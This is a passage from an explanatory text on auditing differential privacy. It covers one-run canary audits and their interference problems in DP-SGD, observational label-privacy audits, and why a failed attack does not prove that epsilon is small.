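A one-run audit can fail to find the true epsilon no matter how many canaries it uses. Keinan and colleagues show this with three mechanisms that have no finite epsilon:

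| Mechanism | Share of correct guesses | Why one run misses the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes one record chosen at random | Close to 50% | The output says nothing about the other records |
| Publishes everything with probability p, otherwise nothing | 50% + p/2 | The harmful output is rare |
| Publishes whether the number of 1s is odd | 50% | The auditor does not know the other records |

The last problem, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, also affects DP-SGD. Each update adds together the gradients of many canaries, so uncertainty about one canary makes the others harder to detect. Differential privacy must hold against an observer who knows all the other records, but a one-run auditor includes the other canaries at random and has to guess which were included. Keinan and colleagues show that the audit therefore measures a weaker property related to noiseless privacy.

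In the experiments, DP-SGD had a proven epsilon of 2. The auditor could insert any gradients and see every intermediate model, but the average lower bound on epsilon was only 0.49 when each canary changed a different parameter. Assigning eight canaries to each parameter raised the bound to 0.62, because the benefit of more guesses outweighed the added interference between canaries.

They also propose telling the auditor, after each guess, whether that canary was present. Suppose each of eight canaries adds 1 to a noiseless sum if it is present, and the sum is 5. An auditor who knows that four of the first seven were present can deduce that the eighth was too. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, this method gave higher bounds than the original, and adding more canaries kept improving them.

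*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Gaussian noise. One run can be enough if the output has at least as many coordinates as there are canaries, because each canary can then have its own coordinate. With too few coordinates, the auditor needs more runs. The hospital's noisy count, for example, is a single number, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from one release about how much noise the hospital added.

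*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) argues that existing methods discard information by turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess. Each score is a sum of noisy observations from many training steps, so its distribution approaches a normal one. Using that distribution directly gives tighter bounds from each run.

Random variation between runs still has a large effect on audit results. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. At every epsilon, the results of two leading canary designs differed by less than one standard deviation across runs.

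### Auditing without changing the training data

Inserting canaries or leaving out records can be difficult in a large commercial system. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that starts after training has finished. For each record, the auditor flips a coin and shows the attacker either the true label or one drawn from another model's predictions. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which label it was shown. Since nothing has to be left out of training, the auditor can use every training record as a canary.

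This audit can overestimate the leakage if the substitute labels are unrealistic. Suppose 3% of users click on an advertisement, but the other model predicts clicks for 10%. An attacker who answers "substitute" whenever the label is a click will get 77% of those guesses right without looking at the trained model. The audit would report an epsilon of at least about 1.2 for a model that had leaked nothing.

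Kalemaj and colleagues prove a correction based on the total variation distance between the true and substitute labels. That distance is hard to estimate, so they recommend setting it to zero if the auditor has used the best available model. The result then depends on the assumption that no attacker could tell the two kinds of label apart without the target model.

They tested four methods of training with private labels on CIFAR-10. The lower bounds below are averages for each method, at delta = 0.00001.

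| Claimed epsilon | Range of measured lower bounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43–0.90 |
| 10 | 1.86–2.22 |
| No privacy protection | 2.13–2.53 |

The audit could barely distinguish a claimed epsilon of 10 from no protection. Kalemaj and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to their attack, which used only the finished model's predictions. They also report the highest of 100 bounds calculated with different numbers of guesses. Choosing the highest bound can overstate the statistical confidence, but they found similar results with a fixed number of guesses.

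### When an attack succeeds and when it fails

A successful attack can refute a claimed epsilon. If a mechanism's developers claim epsilon = 1 and a valid audit gives a lower bound of 1.9 with 95% confidence, either the claim is false or the auditor got an unusually misleading sample. The audit must use the same neighbour rule and delta as the claim, and the records inside and outside the training data must not differ in some other way. An auditor who tests 20 correct mechanisms at 95% confidence should expect about one false alarm, so a surprising result is worth checking with newly trained models.

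A failed attack does not prove that epsilon is small, because a better attack, another dataset or more runs might succeed. In 1,000 runs of the code-printing procedure with the patient's record, her code would appear about once, too rarely to prove anything. An auditor looking for her code would need about 18,000 runs on each dataset to show that epsilon exceeds 1 at delta = 0.00001. An auditor who recorded only how often the procedure printed a code would never find a difference, because it prints one equally often with and without her record.

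The protection a given epsilon provides also depends on the attacker's goal. Swanberg and colleagues note that DP-SGD has withstood leading reconstruction attacks at epsilons between 100 and one billion. Such values give almost no formal protection against membership inference, so the attacks failed because reconstructing a whole record is hard.

An audit can also find no violation because it tests a different mechanism from the one real programs run. Many audits had found no violation in DP-SGD, but Wang and colleagues point out that these audits left out the division by the batch size, the step that can weaken the guarantee in real programs.
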